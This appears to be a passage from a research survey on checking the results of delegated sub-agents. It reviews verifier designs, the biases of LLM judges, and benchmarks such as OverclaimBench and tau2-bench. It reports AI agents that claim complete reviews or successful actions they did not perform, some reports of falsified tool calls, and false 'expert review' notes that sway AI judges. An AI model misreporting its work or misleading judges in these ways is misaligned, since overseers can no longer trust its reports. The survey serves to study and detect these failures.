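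A verifier with access to the files could search for the imports and find the missing calls. But to confirm "every", it has to redo most of the sub-agent's job. In VeriMAP, the verifier runs on the same model as the sub-agent, so it may make the same mistake with the opening bracket. It receives the sub-agent's input and output but not its trace, so it can't tell how many files the sub-agent opened.

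### When the plan is mistaken

The planner bases both the instruction and the check on the same interpretation of the task, so the check can't catch a mistake in that interpretation. For example, if the planner wrongly assumes that every use of `parse_date` contains the text `parse_date(`, it tells the sub-agent to search for that text and then tests whether each reported line contains it. A sub-agent that follows the instruction perfectly will pass, even if it misses uses that the user wanted to find.

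Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a weak planner can write poor checks, and that badly specified checks could reinforce flawed reasoning. Retrying can't correct a poor check, because the error messages only direct the sub-agent back towards the plan. Replanning can't either, because it starts only when a check fails. The same problem arises when agents write graders for their own work.

A check must come from somewhere other than the plan. A separate verifier can write it from the user's original request, or people can write it. *VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025) proposes a set of standard sub-agents, each with criteria written by people and a verifier trained on human judgments of the sub-agent's work. The verifier also uses the sub-agent's confidence and its position in the plan. This suits recurring jobs such as adding numbers or sorting a list, for which someone can write the criteria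 once. But Sung and colleagues removed invalid plans by hand before their tests, so they didn't test what happens when every sub-agent does its job well under a bad plan.

### VMAO: a model decides whether to replan

Verified Multi-Agent Orchestration, or VMAO, uses no Python checks. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), who work at Amazon Web Services and HSBC, designed it for market research. A planner splits a query into sub-questions, each with criteria for a complete answer, and specialised sub-agents research them. For each answer, a verifier model then fills in five fields:

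- a status of complete, partial or incomplete
- a completeness score from 0 to 1
- any missing aspects
- any contradictions
- a recommendation to accept, retry or escalate

If the verifier finds gaps, the system retries weak sub-questions or adds new ones. It stops when 80% of the sub-questions are complete, when a further round would bring little improvement, or when it reaches a limit of three rounds or a million tokens. It also stops early when confidence is high.

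Zhang and colleagues tested VMAO on 25 queries from industry experts, such as what explains a change in customer satisfaction. They compared it with a single agent and with a fixed sequence of agents that had no verifier.

| System | Completeness (1–5) | Source quality (1–5) | Tokens per query | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3.1 | 2.6 | 100,000 | 165 s |
| Fixed sequence | 3.5 | 3.2 | 350,000 | 420 s |
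| VMAO | 4.2 | 4.1 | 850,000 | 900 s |

Claude Opus 4.5 both scored the answers and served as VMAO's verifier. VMAO therefore revised its answers until they passed checks by the same model that later scored them, which may have raised its scores without making the answers more useful. Human experts reviewed the scores and changed fewer than 15% of them, usually by half a point. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model and the experts agreed, but the experts started from the model's scores, which could have influenced them, so independent scoring would have been stronger evidence.

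The trial also doesn't show whether verification or extra work caused the gain. VMAO used 8.5 times as many tokens as the single agent and almost 2.5 times as many as the fixed sequence. No baseline had the same token budget, and no trial included a version with retries but no verifier. Most corrective actions were retries of incomplete sub-questions, often because a tool had failed or a search had returned too little. A system that retried sub-questions at random might have achieved part of the improvement.

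More than three-quarters of the queries ended because VMAO ran into a limit or stopped improving, not because the verifier had declared the research complete. Even a complete answer can be false. "I reviewed all 40 files and found three uses" answers the question fully, so a verifier that looks for gaps has no reason to reject it. Zhang and colleagues chose to check for completeness because their queries have no single right answer, but individual statements in a market report, such as a revenue figure, can still be false.

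### Structured fields around the text

VMAO's verifier adds fields to a result after the sub-agent has finished. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) have the agents themselves supply more structure in *HTN-Orchestrate*, a system with a planner at the top and an orchestrator for each sub-task. An orchestrator returns a summary, an outcome and references to the evidence. The outcome is either "resolved" or "exhausted unresolved", which means that the agents ran out of promising routes before they could establish the answer. For the 40-file job, the result might look like this:

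`{"summary": "Three uses found; legacy/ could not be opened.", "outcome": "exhausted_unresolved", "evidence": ["reports.py:12", "reports.py:88", "export.py:7"]}`

The sub-agents report whether each condition in the question is supported, contradicted or unresolved. They also cite sources, note where those sources conflict, and give a confidence from 0 to 1. A verifier sub-agent can recheck an answer and mark it as confirmed, incomplete or in need of correction. If the plan fails, the system carries over to the next plan only facts that come with a source and a word-for-word quotation.

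These fields make an orchestrator less likely to drop a doubt when it summarises, and a program can act on "unresolved" without interpreting any prose. But a model still fills them in, and an agent that missed the renamed imports will write "resolved" in error.

On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find facts on the web, HTN-Orchestrate answered 89.7% of the questions correctly. A team of agents running on the same model without the hierarchical plan scored 87.3%. Deng and colleagues also removed three components one at a time on a sample of 200 questions, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to between 89.5% and 90.5%, a loss of three to five questions. They didn't remove the verifier or the outcome field, so it is unknown how much either contributes.

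In this sample, a rebuilt plan was a useful warning sign. The system answered 157 of 165 questions (95%) correctly when it never had to rebuild its plan, and 27 of 35 (77%) when it did. An orchestrator could check an answer more closely when the plan was rebuilt, without relying on the agents' stated confidence. However, half of the 16 wrong answers came from runs with no rebuild.

In *AgentFixer*, Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) combine rules with model judges to examine the messages inside IBM's CUGA agent system. Four of their 15 detectors use fixed rules, for instance to find invalid Python or a value that changed between input and output. The other 11 ask a language model whether, for example, an output follows its instructions or an action matches the stated reasoning. The researchers ran the detectors on recordings of 24 tasks, so they diagnosed problems afterward rather than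 checking each result before the system accepted it.

The detectors reported problems at rates of 64% to 88%, but Mulian and colleagues say that many of these problems were harmless. Detectors this sensitive would reject a lot of good work if they were used as an acceptance test. They were more useful for finding faults in the system's design. The researchers rewrote prompts in response to the findings, which raised success within three attempts on 204 web tasks from 47% to 52% for GPT-4o and from 35% to 42% for Mistral Medium. They also report that unreadable output, such as malformed JSON, accounted for 38% of task failures. A schema check can catch much of this output.

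### Checking one claim at a time

A long report can be mostly right and still contain a false sentence. Claim-level checking avoids having to accept or reject the whole text. Most versions follow roughly the same steps:

1. Split the report into single claims. The instructions in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) require each claim to state one fact, keep its original meaning, be verifiable, and make sense without the surrounding text. "One of them looks like dead code" would become "The call on line 88 of `reports.py` looks like dead code".
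2. Decide which claims need evidence. *SciLens* (2026), which checks statements about scientific tables, separates central claims about values and comparisons from background such as definitions and motives.
3. Find evidence for each claim, such as a table cell, a passage in a source or a line in a log.
4. Test whether that evidence supports the claim.
5. Mark any claim without adequate evidence as unsupported, which is different from marking it false.

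The test in step 4 can depend on the type of claim. In *ScientistOne* (2026), a system that writes research papers, a program compares each number with the experiment's log, allowing for differences in units. For a citation, a model judges whether the cited paper's abstract supports the sentence. The system deletes claims that its own writer has tagged as unsourced. *FactReview* (2026) checks scientific papers by running their published code where possible, which produces new evidence rather than relying on the paper's text.

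*CompareDR* (2026) judges separately whether the cited source supports each claim and whether the evidence as a whole does. These judgments can differ because a report can quote a web page accurately when the page is wrong, or state something true and cite a page that doesn't mention it. The instructions also specify that failing to obtain a source doesn't count as contradicting the claim, and that a source supporting only part of a claim is rated "partial".

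The 40-file reply implies its most dangerous claim, that there are no other uses, without stating it. A program that mechanically splits the text into claims may produce three true claims about three lines and miss this one. Claim-level checking tests only what a report states, so someone has to add the claim of completeness to the list of claims to check.

Checking by human experts can be slow. *DeepFact* (2026) reports that verifying a single claim in a research agent's report could take hours if the claim fell slightly outside the checker's specialty. Even annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of one branch of language model research were slower and less accurate on a neighbouring branch. This is one reason developers use models to do the checking.

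### How accurate are model judges?

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models as judges. Each model received an agent's output and one requirement, and judged whether the output met it. Two groups of people had independently labelled all 2,458 cases, agreeing on 90.4% and then resolving their disagreements.

The researchers scored the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of how often a judge accepts outputs that meet the requirement and how often it rejects those that don't. Guessing gives 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged research reports best, with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 judged coding traces best, with 89.4%. The human labellers scored 94.5% and 90.5% respectively against the settled labels, so the best models were about as reliable as trained people. Other models did much worse on coding traces, especially on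 questions about tool use, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1%.

These figures probably overstate how well a judge would check delegated work. Peng and colleagues removed requirements that were ambiguous, subjective or dependent on missing information. The judge also only had to decide whether the output met a clear requirement, without having to find out what was true in the world. Newer models may do better, though.

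Other results are less encouraging. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a study in which different models' ratings of code quality agreed only moderately, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement. It also cites a finding that judges noticed only 45% of the defects in an agent's trace when the final answer was correct. Such a judge would often fail to notice that a sub-agent had opened only 12 files if it happened to report the right number.

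Model judges also have known biases:

- Many prefer longer answers, although *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones.
- They may favour text from the same model, a tendency that *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls especially concerning. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also found it in judges that handle images.
- They give extra credit to statements from authorities and to majority opinions. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that invented references and rich formatting sway them too.
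- When they compare two answers, the order can affect the choice.

The last bias doesn't arise when a verifier judges a single report. More generally, *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) points out that earlier research on judges mostly concerns which fluent text people prefer, whereas a tool call is right or wrong because of its structure. The size of a bias in judging chat answers may therefore be a poor guide to its size in checking agents' work.

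Judges with access to tools can still be misled by a false claim of expert review. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges that had an agent's full trace and could inspect its files, query its database or run its code. Adding a false note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40% of a judge's previously correct verdicts. In about 70% of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert.

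In most of the tests, judges were more easily swayed to reject good work than to approve bad work. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs and the closest of the five to the `parse_date` job. The note had about half as much effect in the middle of the agent's trace as in the judge's instructions. An orchestrator should therefore avoid telling a verifier that someone else has already approved the work. A sub-agent's claim that its result was "checked" could have some of the same effect.

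### What an imperfect verifier lets through

Suppose that 20% of sub-agents' results are wrong, and that a verifier catches 80% of the wrong ones but also rejects 10% of the good ones. Its balanced accuracy is 85%, the score that Claude Opus 4.7 achieved on coding traces in Peng and colleagues' test. Out of 100 results:

- 20 are wrong, of which the verifier rejects 16 and accepts 4.
- 80 are right, of which it rejects 8 and accepts 72.

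The verifier accepts 76 of the 100 results, 4 of which are wrong, and rejects 24, 8 of which (a third) are right. This cuts the error rate from 20% to 5.3%, but a job usually depends on several results. If a job has ten independent sub-tasks, the chance that all ten accepted results are right is (72/76)¹⁰, or about 58%, compared with 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, without a verifier.

The same verifier performs very differently when the sub-agents are better or worse:

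| Results wrong before checking | Accepted results that are wrong | Rejected results that were right | Chance that ten accepted results are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 70% | 89% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 33% | 58% |
| 50% | 18.2% | 11% | 13% |

Most of the verifier's rejections are false alarms when the sub-agents are good, and the main drawback is repeated work. If the sub-agents are poor, the verifier is usually right to reject a result, but it still accepts too many errors.

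Adding more checks also means rejecting more good results when a result must pass all of them. If ten checks each wrongly reject 2% of good results, and their errors are independent, together they reject about 18% of good results.

Retries don't improve the 5.3% if each attempt has the same chances as the first. They mainly ensure that the orchestrator gets a result it can accept. They can do harm on a sub-task that the sub-agent always gets wrong, because each attempt is another chance for the verifier to accept a wrong answer. If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers, the chance that it accepts one within three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Over the 15 attempts that VeriMAP's limits allow, it would be 96%.

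All of this assumes that the verifier's mistakes are independent of the sub-agent's. Suppose half of the wrong results come from a mistaken plan that also shaped the check, so the verifier accepts all of those and catches 80% of the others. It accepts 12 wrong results along with the 72 right ones, so 14.3% of the accepted results are wrong. Even if the verifier caught all the other mistakes, 12.2% of the accepted results would still be wrong.

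## Measurements that compare the report with the record of the work

A verifier that judges the quality of a result needs some idea of what a good result looks like. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by testing only whether the report accurately describes the work. They let agents do ordinary tasks, without planting errors in the reports, and then compare each report with a record of the work, either the trace or the end state (what the agent left behind).

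If a sub-agent replies "I reviewed all 40 files and found three uses", the trace can be used to check whether it reviewed all 40 files, but not whether the count is right. The end state doesn't help check either claim, because a search changes nothing. When the agent claims to have changed something, as in "I replaced every call", the end state is a better test than the trace.

### OverclaimBench

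Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five review jobs, each ending in a one-page brief. Three jobs involved code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of a cloud infrastructure configuration (100 files) and a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files). The other two were vetting 240 mathematical proofs and turning 519 documents from a software team's backlog into a plan. Each job fitted into the context window of every proprietary model, so those agents had room to read everything. The prompts put no pressure on the agents to claim success and included a request to explain how they had scoped their review.

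Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code jobs, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers measured them like this:

1. Before the runs, a program listed every line of text that appears in only one file.
2. After each run, it looked for those lines in the output of the agent's tool calls. A file counted as touched if at least one of its lines had appeared.
3. If any file was untouched, a judge model (Claude Opus 4.8) received the agent's final report and the list of touched and untouched files. It decided whether the agent had falsely claimed a complete review, left the gap unmentioned or admitted it.

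This test is lenient because one line from a long file is enough to count the file as touched. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. The test is strict about searches, however. A search that finds no match in a file prints nothing from it, so the file counts as untouched. The test therefore suits jobs that require the agent to read the material, as these five did.

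Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading, which Smyth and colleagues define as claiming a complete review or not disclosing the gap. The table also shows how many of the defects the researchers planted in the files went unreported.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
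| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files out and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files out and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files out and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

In the most extreme of the published examples, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. Other reports were misleading even though every sentence was true. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them. A program that checked each sentence of that report against the trace would not flag it.

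The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. How the models compare depends on whether failing to mention the gap counts as misleading. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but didn't mention the gap in another 65.9%. The narrower figure of 52.8%, which counts only false claims of a complete review, is more appropriate for readers who think an agent may reasonably select files without listing the ones it skipped. But the prompt asked how the agent scoped its work, which makes the omission harder to excuse.

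Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is the cause. If the grader sees only a convincing report during training, an agent that falsely claims to have finished earns the same reward as one that did finish, with less work. They did not test this explanation.

### What overclaiming hides

Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the rate for agents that touched every file. The paper's discussion describes these agents as 1.8 times more likely to miss at least one defect, but the rates are percentages of defects, not of runs.

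The misses occurred mostly because the agents had not read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the evidence for them had appeared in a tool's output, and 1.8% when it had not. The misses can't be attributed to the false claim, because agents that admitted the gap missed even more, 76.8%. The pooled figures also don't correct for differences in difficulty between the jobs.

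One Claude Opus 5 report stated that the agent had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and identified the unread ones as the main gap. An orchestrator could then send a second sub-agent to read the rest, which it would have no reason to do if the report had falsely claimed a complete review.

### Required and forbidden delegation

The main experiment let agents choose whether to use sub-agents. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues made that choice for them. Six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, did each of the same five jobs 20 times with an instruction to use sub-agents for substantial parts of the work, and 20 times with an instruction to work alone. All the agents complied.

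The figures below combine the six models, with 600 runs in each condition. The counts of reports follow from the published percentages.

| | Sub-agents forbidden | Sub-agents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| – claimed a complete review | 207 | 98 |
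| – did not mention the gap | 69 | 85 |
| – admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation improved the work, with every model touching more files, reading more lines and reporting more defects. But across the six models, 83% to 100% of reports on incomplete delegated reviews didn't disclose that work was missing. The lowest figure comes from only six incomplete reviews by Claude Opus 5, five of which were misleading.

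Delegation turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones, so the 80.7% and 93.8% figures describe different sets of runs, and the rise doesn't show that delegation makes agents less honest. If the agents that would have admitted a gap were also the ones most likely to close it with more help, the percentage would rise among the remaining incomplete reviews even if no agent behaved differently. As a share of all 600 runs, misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31%. Claude Sonnet 5 was the exception, with 45 misleading reports when it worked alone and 48 when it delegated. Overall, a report from a delegating agent is less likely to mislead the user, but when the review is incomplete, the agent is less likely to disclose what it left out.

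The pattern was different when agents decided for themselves whether to delegate. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 55.8% of their incomplete runs with sub-agents and 74.1% of those without. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled one because the agents delegated more on some jobs than others.

### Who misreported?

The delegation experiment does not show whether the orchestrator or a sub-agent was the source of a misleading report. Smyth and colleagues pooled everything that the orchestrator and its sub-agents read, and the judge saw only the final report. Suppose that the pooled record for the 40-file job shows 12 touched files, and that the final report claims all 40. At least three different histories fit:

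- The sub-agent opened 12 files and claimed 40, and the orchestrator repeated the claim.
- The sub-agent wrote that it had opened 12 files, and the orchestrator dropped this when it summarised.
- The orchestrator assigned only 12 files, the sub-agent read and reported those correctly, and the orchestrator described the result as a review of all 40.

A check on the sub-agent's reply would catch the first of these and miss the others. The distinction also affects what counts as an overclaim, which Smyth and colleagues define as a claim contradicted by evidence in the agent's own context. In the first history, the orchestrator has no such evidence because the sub-agent's trace never entered its context, so its false claim is not an overclaim. It passed on the claim without checking it, which Anthropic acknowledges Claude Opus 5 tends to do.

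The existing recordings could probably answer the question. The researchers already collect each sub-agent's session separately before they merge the reads. They could compare each reply with that sub-agent's trace, then compare the final report with the replies. An orchestrator can also do some checking itself. In one infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 gave part of the reading to a sub-agent and, by its own account, confirmed the main findings before including them. One of those findings was the planted defect, a switched-off fraud alarm.

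### How far the figures reach

Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to elicit overclaims. They used large folders, nested directories and defects whose evidence was spread over several files, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaims. They warn against applying the overclaim rates to agents' work in general. A sub-agent with 40 short files has an easier job than one with 519 documents, and might overclaim much less. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison against that model or its maker.

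Five jobs are a small sample, no matter how many times each agent repeats them. The agents may also have noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently, although the prompts avoided anything that resembled a test.

The judge appears to be consistent. The researchers had it assess each incomplete run eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of those runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had claimed a complete review or had only failed to mention the gap, and both count as misleading. Consistency doesn't prove that the verdicts are right. To keep the files and planted defects out of training data, the researchers share them only with vetted organisations, so other groups can't easily check the verdicts.

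### Comparing a claim with the end state

If an agent claims to have changed something, a program can check the result without examining the agent's steps. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty, as the guest discovers at check-in.

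ThinkingBox is a test environment for such tasks. It starts every run from the same records, lets the agent change them only through a fixed set of tools, and then compares the whole database with its expected state. In the quiet-room task, the booking must contain the request and the support ticket must be closed with the right resolution. Comparing the whole database also catches unwanted changes, such as an edit to another guest's booking. Microsoft advises against testing the order of the tool calls, since reading the ticket before the booking isn't a mistake. A judge model checks only what the database doesn't show, such as whether the agent warned the guest that quiet rooms depend on availability.

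Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 of these business tasks 20 times on each model. Claude Opus 5 had the best average, passing 66.5% of attempts, but it passed all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of the tasks. So a developer who has confirmed that an agent can do a task still has to check the end state each time. On average across models, about 10% of failed runs completed a change, but the wrong one, for example to the wrong record. Most of the others failed to recover from an error or an unsuccessful lookup, and some carried on as if the action had worked. Li and colleagues sorted the failures by what went wrong in the trace, so their figures don't show how many failed runs ended with a claim of success.

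Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted false claims of success in published recordings from two benchmarks. In one of them, tau2-bench, agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 ended in the wrong state. Advani searched the closing messages of those runs for phrases that claim success, such as "has been processed", and for phrases that admit failure. This method classified 36% of the failures as false successes, 44% as honest and the rest as unclear. The false-success rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a Qwen model trained to reason at length before it answers. That model's reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

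Searching for phrases is crude, because a message may truthfully report a refund in a run that failed only because the agent did not also cancel a booking. But when Advani checked 200 of the labels by hand, 91.5% were correct.

The second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids the problem of wording because some of its agents end by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success". This figure excludes two of the four agent designs because they always write "success" when they finish. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o.

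False successes made up 3% of failures in the telephone company's tasks, compared with 45% to 48% in the airline's and the shop's. In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer could also act on the system and see whether a repair had worked. Advani suggests that this independent check may discourage false claims, but treats this as a hypothesis because only one set of tasks worked this way and it contained 15 false successes.

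An agent can also finish the work but fail to report it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) separately scores whether an agent in a simulated physical environment achieved the required state and whether it reported this correctly. Some runs use up their steps without any report, and the benchmark counts these as failures even if the work is finished.

### How often is "done" false?

Most of these studies measure the share of failures that ended with a claim of success. An orchestrator has only the claim, so it needs the share of success claims that are false, which can be very different.

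Suppose that every successful run and half of all failed runs end with a claim of success. If 10% of runs fail, then out of 100 runs the orchestrator receives 95 claims of success, of which 5 are false, or about 5%. If half of the runs fail, it receives 75 claims, of which 25 are false, or about 33%. The agents misreport failures at the same rate in both cases, but a claim of success is much less reliable in the second.

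Advani's customer-service runs resemble the first case. There were 8,146 successes and 616 false successes, so if every successful run claimed success, about 7% of the claims were false. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that pursue cases on behalf of patients, is closer to the second. Two reviewers who didn't know the outcomes found 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, and 233 of those (32%) came from runs that had missed required outcomes. In 71% of the incomplete runs, the agent itself had ended the run with required work still open, and few were incomplete because they ran out of time.

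A developer can estimate this rate for a system by checking a sample of its completion claims against the end state. A rate from another benchmark is a poor substitute, because the rate depends on how hard the tasks are.

### Reading the report or looking at the evidence

Advani also tested whether model judges could pick out the false successes, and they did little better than chance. Their performance was measured by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge scores a random false success as more suspicious than a random real success. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. Five models with various prompts reached at most 0.64, and giving them the full task specification did not help. The judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success. These judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were older than the best ones in Peng and colleagues'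 tests.

A simple program that counts words and pairs of words did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its flags were false alarms, and its AUROC fell to about 0.7 or below when Advani trained it on the airline and tested it on the shop, or the reverse. The program learns how agents in one setting tend to write and act when they have failed. It could help a developer choose which reports to check first, but it doesn't show whether a particular booking exists. For high-stakes work, Advani recommends comparing the claim directly with the state of the system.

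A judge can do much better if it looks at direct evidence of the outcome. In *RUIBench* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex controlled robots. Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9%. The researchers then showed a fresh judge only the final camera images that the agent had received. The judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, so the agents usually had evidence of the failure when they reported success. A practical verifier would also have to accept true claims, and these two recognition rates don't measure whether the judge does.

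In *RUIBench*, telling the agent which individual actions had failed reduced the share of failed attempts that ended in a completion claim only slightly, from 87.5% to 81.2%. A task can fail even when every action succeeds, just as a sub-agent's searches can all run without an error and still miss four calls.

### Tracking the evidence for each requirement

Research questions often have no end state to inspect. *When Is Enough Not Enough?* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies web-search questions whose answer must meet several conditions at once. Its method, the Epistemic Ledger, records whether the search results support each condition, contradict it or leave it unknown, and whether the agent's reasoning affirms the condition, denies it or doesn't address it. A model fills in both records as it reads the trace. If the agent answers while any condition lacks support, the answer is "underverified",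 even if it is correct.

The two entries together separate four ways of stopping too soon. The examples apply them to the search for `parse_date`.

| Pattern | What the ledger contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | No evidence, but the agent affirms the condition | It states that `legacy/` contains no uses without having opened it |
| Overlooked refutation | Contrary evidence that the agent doesn't accept | Its search output shows an import under another name, and it still reports only direct calls |
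| Stagnation | No change over the last three steps, with a condition still open | It repeats the same search and then stops |
| Premature exit | A condition that the agent never addresses | It never considers that files might rename the function |

Ko and colleagues also gave agents a running version of the ledger while they worked, which reduced underverified answers by up to 26.5% and raised accuracy by up to 11.6%. An orchestrator could use the same list of conditions to check a sub-agent's reply. However, a model lists the conditions and checks whether the evidence meets them. If it leaves out renamed imports, the ledger for the 40-file job will look complete without them.

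*LEDGER* (2026), a separate system despite its name, turns the recording of an agent's session into a graph so that a person can follow a claim back to its evidence. A claim links to the actions and files that support it, and each of those links to the original entries in the recording. A reviewer who doubts "I reviewed all 40 files" could follow the links from that sentence to the files the agent opened, without reading the session from the beginning.

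The trace entries at the bottom of the graph are fixed, but the process that builds the layers above them is not fully deterministic, so another run on the same session might produce different links. A wrong link could make an unsupported claim look supported. The paper therefore presents the graph as an aid to auditing and keeps the original entries visible so that reviewers can check the links too. It also calls for tests of how stable the graphs are. An orchestrator that accepted a claim only because the graph contained a link would still be relying on a summary that could be wrong.

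### What a trace cannot settle

All these comparisons require a record kept by software that the agent can't alter. In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found falsified tool calls in some agents' transcripts.

Even an accurate trace shows only what text reached the agent. In OverclaimBench, agents failed to report about one in six planted defects although every line of the evidence had appeared in their tool output. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign the proof off. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, then approved the proof. In those runs it also stated that every step had a justification, when the faulty step was the only one without any. Smyth and colleagues' interpretation is that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and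 written down the version it expected. An agent may also notice a defect and then leave it out when writing the summary. The trace would show a complete reading either way, so checking whether the agent understood a file requires reading the file again.

The trace also can't show that the agent was doing the right job. For example, a sub-agent might search for `parse_datetime` by mistake. To catch this, someone has to compare the trace with the orchestrator's instruction, and the instruction with the user's request.

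## Observation of coding agents in real use

Smyth and colleagues designed OverclaimBench to elicit false claims, so recordings of developers working on their own projects are better evidence of how often agents misreport ordinary work. But these recordings have no planted errors or defined end state, so researchers have to work out afterwards which reports were false, and their method affects which ones they count.

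### Reports that developers challenged

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions between coding agents and developers who worked on public projects and had agreed to the logging. The researchers started with 1,221 passages that an earlier study had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept the cases in which a developer challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the mistake. This left 395 claims, 339 of which had records complete enough to classify.

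In one case, a developer's program failed because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist before anything tried to use them. The same errors returned when the developer restarted the server. The new code discarded every database instruction because each one began with a comment.

The table shows the four categories and eleven subtypes. Some claims had more than one label, so the counts add up to more than 339.

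| Category | Claims | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | Unfinished work reported as complete (110), behaviour that fails under a promised condition (71), an intermediate result taken as proof that the whole thing works (56) |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Wrong result of a check (21), wrong account of the agent's actions (13), wrong quantity (11) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Unsupported cause (25), incorrect rule (17) |
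| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Wrong object (13), wrong version (12), wrong source (3) |

Only 3.8% of the incorrect claims misstated the agent's own actions, as an agent would if it opened 12 files and reported, "I reviewed all 40 files." Many of the others followed real edits and passing tests, but the agent drew the wrong conclusions from them. A check that only confirms that the agent took the actions it lists would accept those reports.

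These shares depend on what developers notice. Developers will notice a broken feature when they try it, but a file the agent didn't read produces no symptom, so false claims about coverage are probably more common than this collection suggests. The collection also leaves out mistakes that the agent refused to admit.

### Passing tests and a healthy service

In case r6748, an agent was working on a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". However, it had uploaded its work to the main copy of the project, while the pull request was linked to the contributor's own copy. The developer noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent first tried another branch name, which changed nothing, before finding the right copy and uploading the work there.

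An end-state check would have caught this by comparing the identifier of the latest version on the pull request with that of the merged work. More tests wouldn't have, because nothing was wrong with the code. The agent eventually compared the identifiers itself. The orchestrator could write this comparison as an acceptance test before the work begins, because it doesn't depend on how the agent does the merge.

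In case r4587, the agent uploaded a fix for a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health result was genuine, but it listed an older version. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not started. A program could have caught the mistake by comparing the version in the health result with the version that contained the fix. An end-state check has to test something the work was supposed to change. A live check of the service's health alone would have passed, because the old version was healthy too.

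Yang and colleagues examined 286 cases in which a problem was discovered late. Dealing with the problem took a median of three further messages from the developer and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity, and a tenth of the cases took more than 32 minutes. These times include the agent's responses and tool calls but not the developer's own work.

### When "might" becomes "does"

Case r4210 involved an application that played no sound. The audio passed through several processing components, the last of which passed it to the player. A delegated assessment suggested that this last component might not be receiving any audio. In the final report, the agent stated as fact that the component produces a stream that "doesn't carry audio data". The agent had observed nothing that singled out that component. Bypassing the processing chain later worked, but this removed several components at once,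 so the fault could have been in any of them.

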